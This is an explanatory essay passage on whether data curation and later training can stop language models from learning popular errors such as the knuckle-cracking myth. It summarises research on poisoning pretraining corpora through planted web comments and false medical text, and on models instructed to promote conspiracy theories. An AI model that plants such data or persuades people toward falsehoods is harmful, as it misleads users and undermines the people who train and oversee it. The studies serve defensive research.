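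Grok was not necessarily wrong about the other 42%. If professionals agree with each other on only six posts in ten, many of the posts must be hard to judge, and agreement with a professional is only a rough guide to accuracy. Few of the posts are likely to resemble the knuckle claim, since the requests were mostly about politics, economics and current events.

Wack and Warren studied another 47,899 requests to Grok from early 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, so it wasn't just confirming or rejecting everything. But only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers can't tell whether the verdict rests on expert evidence or on a claim that many websites have copied.

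These verdicts influence people. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But the direction of the influence depends on the model's instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model told to argue for or against it. Models arguing for the theory raised belief in it substantially, just as models arguing against it lowered belief. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting a conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 refused nearly all requests to promote one.

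A widely shared account of events can be wrong. Matthews notes that the television networks made it hard to challenge the dominant view, and that CBS fired a reporter in 1961 for siding with civil rights activists. He also points out that the leading chatbots learn from very similar collections of text. If they have learned the same error, asking a second chatbot to check the first will add little. Tan and colleagues found that two open models rarely shared the same persistent error, which is somewhat reassuring, but they used ordinary quiz questions. Deferring to experts also fails when the experts have repeated one another's errors. A chatbot that summarised the papers in Greenberg's study would probably have endorsed the beta amyloid claim, because those papers seldom cited the evidence against it.

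## Can data curation remove inherited errors?

Data curation can keep an error out of a model if developers know which error to look for, but most routine curation doesn't include checking for errors. Developers delete duplicates, drop pages that seem badly written or useless, and give some sources extra weight. Each step changes how often a myth and its correction appear in the training data. No known study has removed a popular error from a real pretraining corpus and tested whether a model trained on the remaining data still learned it, so the evidence comes from studies of related problems, such as planted propaganda and dangerous scientific knowledge.

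### Removing copies

*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) describes the usual ways of deduplicating a corpus. One method finds any run of 50 or more tokens that appears twice and deletes the extra copy. Another, MinHash, estimates how much wording two documents share and drops one if the overlap is large. A third represents each document's meaning as a list of numbers and removes documents whose numbers are very close.

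Deduplication reduces word-for-word copying. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text, Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that deleting exact repeats cut how much training text a model reproduces verbatim about tenfold.

But popular errors spread by retelling, and these methods miss even lightly edited copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added invented 100-token passages and altered copies of them to the training text of four small models. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 60–65% as much to a model's memorization of the original passage as an exact copy did. A copy with half its tokens replaced contributed 13–19% as much. They also searched SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage that still appeared 1,000 times had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies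 that differed in about a tenth of their tokens.

These experiments measured how well models memorized wording, which depended far more on shared words than on shared meaning. A complete paraphrase should therefore add little to a model's memory of a particular sentence about knuckles, but it can still help the model learn the claim.

Deduplication can also shift the balance between a claim and its correction, in either direction. Suppose a thousand sites copy one article that asserts the knuckle myth, and 300 writers debunk it in their own words. Removing the copies leaves one assertion and 300 corrections. But with a folk belief, the correction may well be the text that gets copied. If a thousand newspapers print the same agency story debunking the myth, and 400 forum users repeat the myth in their own words, deduplication leaves one correction and 400 assertions.

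### What quality filters select

Quality filters select for style and usefulness. The DataComp-LM classifier favours pages that resemble AI-written replies and top-voted Reddit explanations. FineWeb-Edu, another widely used corpus, keeps pages that a classifier rates as educational. A clear, school-style page repeating the myth that cracking your knuckles wears out the joints could score well with either classifier.

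There is one direct measurement of how such a filter affects truthfulness. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained one model on RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, and another on the part of it that the DataComp-LM classifier selected. Both models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. The filter raised the average score on ten tests from 53.2% to 55.7%, but the score on one of them, TruthfulQA, fell from 36.7% to 35.2%. Applying the classifier again and keeping the best 70% raised the TruthfulQA score to 37.8%, as did training on 50% more text without further selection. TruthfulQA has only about 800 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The filter seems to have made the models better at most things, with no clear effect on misconceptions.

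The model trained on the selected text also became less truthful as it learned. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% after 16 billion tokens to 35.2% at the end, while its average score rose from 48.7% to 55.7%. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021, with larger models doing worse on their questions.

Another weakness is that filters keep or discard whole pages. Commenters below a newspaper article that debunks the knuckle myth may insist that the myth is true, and their comments stay or go with the article. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in comments would reach a corpus. They took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the published filters for Olmo 3's corpus, without posting anything on live sites.

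Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of pages. The text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates suggests that 0.13% of all pages would get through with comments, about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 corpus. Deduplicating whole documents didn't change what survived. Pages with their original comments passed slightly more often, at 7.2%, but the researchers don't consider the difference significant. The filters removed most pages with comments, but not because of what the comments claimed.

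One remedy they suggest is to separate comments from the main text and filter them on their own, or drop them. This would remove many casual assertions of a myth, but also any comments that corrected the article above them.

### Removing a topic

Filtering by topic works if developers can describe what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The filter then flagged the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two of those terms. The strictest version deleted all the flagged documents. A milder version, applied to the later stage of training, passed them to a classifier trained to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Filtering used less than 1%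 as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had to judge each answer to a weapons-related question separately, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, the filtered models still knew less about it than models whose safeguards came from later training.

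Popular errors are harder to filter out. Removing every page that mentions both knuckles and arthritis would also remove the pages that debunk the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the model might then infer the myth from general text about worn joints. Each myth would need a classifier trained to distinguish pages that assert it from pages that deny it. O'Brien and colleagues started from an expert collection that covered only a few dangerous subjects and, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make.

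They also suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents. Developers who filtered out toxic text had less success, perhaps because a model can pick up a general tendency from almost anywhere. The knuckle myth seems to fall between the two, since it is a specific claim but appears in all sorts of casual writing. The filtered models could still use information in the prompt, so removing a myth from the corpus wouldn't stop a chatbot from repeating it after finding it in a web search.

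### Checking claims against a reference

Developers could also compare claims with a trusted reference. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this in medicine, checking the models' answers rather than the training text. They first planted false AI-written medical text in the Pile, EleutherAI's public corpus. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with this text significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, put the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. The usual medical tests didn't reveal the damage.

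The team screened for harmful answers by comparing answers with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In a simulation, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful material, according to NYU Langone.

A screen like this might catch the knuckle myth, because a good medical database shouldn't list knuckle cracking as a cause of arthritis. It would presumably also flag true findings too recent to be in the database. Few subjects outside medicine have such databases, and nobody has shown that the method works on trillions of tokens of web text. There it would also have to distinguish pages that assert a myth from pages that quote it.

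Cleaning a corpus might have to be very thorough to make much difference. Graf and colleagues planted text in the training data of small models that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then checked which company the models preferred in new comparisons. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted company 52.5% of the time without the planted text, 63.7% when it made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%. Removing 99% of the planted text would therefore have undone only about 40% of its effect. But probably little else in the corpus argued for the rival companies on the same points. Doctors often debunk the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so removing most of the text that repeats it should have a larger effect.

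### Source labels and extra weight

Developers can label each page with its source instead of deleting doubtful text. Gao and colleagues put the website's name in front of each document for the first 90% of training, but didn't train the model to predict the name. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. On average over the ten tests, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinary one trained on 50% more text.

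The effect on misconceptions was uneven, as their TruthfulQA scores show:

| Training text | Parameters | Without source names | With source names |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (an older web corpus) | 1.6 billion | 32.0% | 39.5% |
| RefinedWeb | 1.6 billion | 36.7% | 38.9% |
| DataComp-LM | 0.6 billion | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| DataComp-LM | 1.6 billion | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| DataComp-LM | 3 billion | 38.1% | 36.4% |
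| DataComp-LM | 8 billion | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Only the gain on C4 is large. The 1.6-billion-parameter models all improved, but the smaller model and both larger ones got slightly worse, so the results don't show that source names reliably help against popular errors.

Replacing each website's name with a meaningless code worked as well as using the real name on the ten-test average. The benefit seems to come from showing which pages belong to the same site, not from the site's reputation. A model could still learn that one site's pages tend to be accurate, but only from how well those pages fit with other text. Sources that repeat a popular error would look reliable by that measure because they match the other pages that repeat it.

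Adding source names to training text can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this kind of labelling on artificial languages with known rules. Models trained with labels were worse than ordinary models at working out the hidden features of a text from a short prompt, and about as good when the prompt was long. This may matter for popular errors, because someone asking about knuckles will probably type one short sentence.

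Giving reliable sources more weight directly changes the proportions a model learns. In the invented corpus, 70% of passages assert the knuckle myth and 30% deny it. If all the denials come from medical sites that never assert the myth, and the training data includes those sites three times, there are 90 denials for every 70 assertions, and the correction becomes the more probable answer. Any weight above 7/3 is enough to put the denials in the majority. Olmo 3's developers already repeat documents they consider high-quality, but there is no known test of how such weighting affects a popular error. It would also multiply any mistake that the favoured sources share. For example, extra weight on scientific papers would have reinforced the beta amyloid claim that Greenberg traced through them.

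### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, for example in the style of a textbook. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted strings of nonsense, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived in meaningful form. Rewriting could therefore turn a forum myth into formal prose, the style that models preferred in Li and colleagues' experiments with conflicting biographies.

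Developers could ask the rewriting model to correct errors. Its corrections would depend on what it had learned, probably from much the same web. It is also unclear how well rewriting documents separately changes what a model learns from them. O'Brien and colleagues tried the reverse, asking a model to add mistakes to biology documents so that a model trained on them would learn false biology. This often raised scores on the biology test instead. They suspect that because each document was rewritten separately, the mistakes did not form a consistent account. Slocum and colleagues did get models to adopt false claims, using documents that all described the same false world. Corrections may also need to be consistent with one another.

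Correcting text before training can work well if the rewriter knows which claim is false. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model on Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the same posts or on neutral text. All the copies then wrote summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

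In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts claimed that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Correcting the posts therefore prevented most of the false claims. The count for the false posts varied widely between training runs, from 2 to 8 of 12 answers, but neither of the other groups made the claim more than once in any run.

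By the end of training, no model reported the true figure of 24 charges, even after the corrected posts. In 86 of 96 cases after false posts, the reported count would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the number of charges exceeded 50 or 100, compared with 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts.

### Correcting a model that has already learned the error

Correction is less dependable once a model has learned a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu tested models that had learned false capitals, such as Berlin for France. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of prompts the models answered with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

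In one experiment, models learned false statements about capitals in place of true ones and were then trained on the true capitals. After this correction, they preferred the right capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons. But in a game that required them to use the same facts, they picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the eight options. Models that received the same correction without having learned the false capitals scored 88.4%. The models that had learned the false capitals rarely chose them in the game either, and their yes-or-no answers had become close to random. The correction had therefore restored their preference for the right capital in direct comparisons but damaged their ability to use that fact in the game.

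The result was much milder when the false statements had appeared beside true ones, as a myth and its correction do on the web. After correction, these models preferred the right capital 98.8% of the time, and their score in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Both experiments used a single small model, and a capital city is a simpler fact than a medical claim. They still give developers a reason to fix the text before training if they can, since a model corrected after training may answer a direct question about knuckles correctly but not use the corrected fact elsewhere.

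### Training on labelled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose a method they call model immunization. A small share of the fine-tuning data consists of false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction, and the model learns to reject the claim or give the correction. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on a mix of 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected and 30,609 ordinary questions and answers.

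The average TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. It had evidently learned something more general than a list of myths, though it did worse on subjects other than health.

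The study compared the trained models with the original models, so the ordinary questions and answers used in training may account for some of the improvement. The rejection test contained only false claims, so a model could also score well by rejecting everything. Raza and colleagues recognise that too much of this training might make models refuse reasonable requests, but they leave that question to later work. Increasing the share of false claims also brought diminishing returns. In one model, raising it from 5% to 20% increased rejections from 79.0% to 85.0%, but the general knowledge score fell from 57.9% to 55.2%.

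How training data presents false claims probably matters. Warnings at the top of false documents had little effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. Immunization instead trains the model to respond to a false claim with a correction, which is closer to what a user needs.

### Can later training do the job instead?

Ordinary fine-tuning may weaken a learned preference even without corrections. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on general conversations and safety examples that didn't mention the promoted companies. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for those companies fell from 71.5% to 54.0%, only 2.7 points above a model that had never seen the planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. If even larger models lose more of the effect, that could help explain why large assistants correct old myths so well. However, a mild preference between two brands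 is easier to change than a widely repeated belief about health.

Training a model to suppress what it has learned may not work permanently. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models that had learned the dangerous biology and were then trained to suppress it. The two did about equally well on direct questions. But when the researchers trained both on ordinary Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the filtered models still lacked it. Someone who adapts an open model could likewise bring back a myth that its makers had only trained it not to repeat.

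Training for accuracy often relies on the model's own judgement, which is a weakness when the model has inherited an error. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on text they had generated and rated as factual often improved accuracy more than fine-tuning them on verified facts. This helps if the model already tends to get the facts right, but a model that has learned a myth well will probably rate it as factual, leaving it in the training set.

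Training a model to abstain also leaves in place the errors it is sure about. A method called R-Tuning separates questions the model is sure about from those it isn't, and teaches it to answer "I don't know" to the second group. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this reduced false answers by 63%. But a model that has learned the knuckle myth well would be sure of it and would still answer, as it would under the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues propose.

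One practical advantage of later training is that developers can repeat it when facts change. According to the survey, a fixed set of training text can't keep up with those changes, and retraining a large model from scratch for each correction would be too expensive.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

All the targeted methods need someone to decide which claims are false. Raza and colleagues propose concentrating on claims that nearly all experts have rejected, such as verified hoaxes, and giving contested claims additional human review. The knuckle myth would be easy to classify, but many health claims would be harder because researchers still disagree or the evidence is thin. Outsiders also have little chance to object to these decisions. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful text, but none had given precise details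 of what they removed or how they checked the results.

Removing minority views can make a model less accurate. A filter that followed the majority of the papers in Greenberg's study would have removed the best evidence that the beta amyloid claim was weak. Adding the contrary view to the corpus, or giving it more weight, is less risky than deleting the popular view, because a later model can still learn from both if the experts change their minds.

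A model also needs to know a myth to correct it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes *easier* to trick into harmful answers. Those researchers suggested that a model may have to understand bad behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this applies to precise scientific knowledge, but it seems likely to apply to folk beliefs. A model that has never seen the knuckle claim has no particular basis for questioning it when a user asks for a poster repeating it. The pages worth keeping state the claim and explain why it is wrong, but those are the pages a keyword filter would be most likely to delete.
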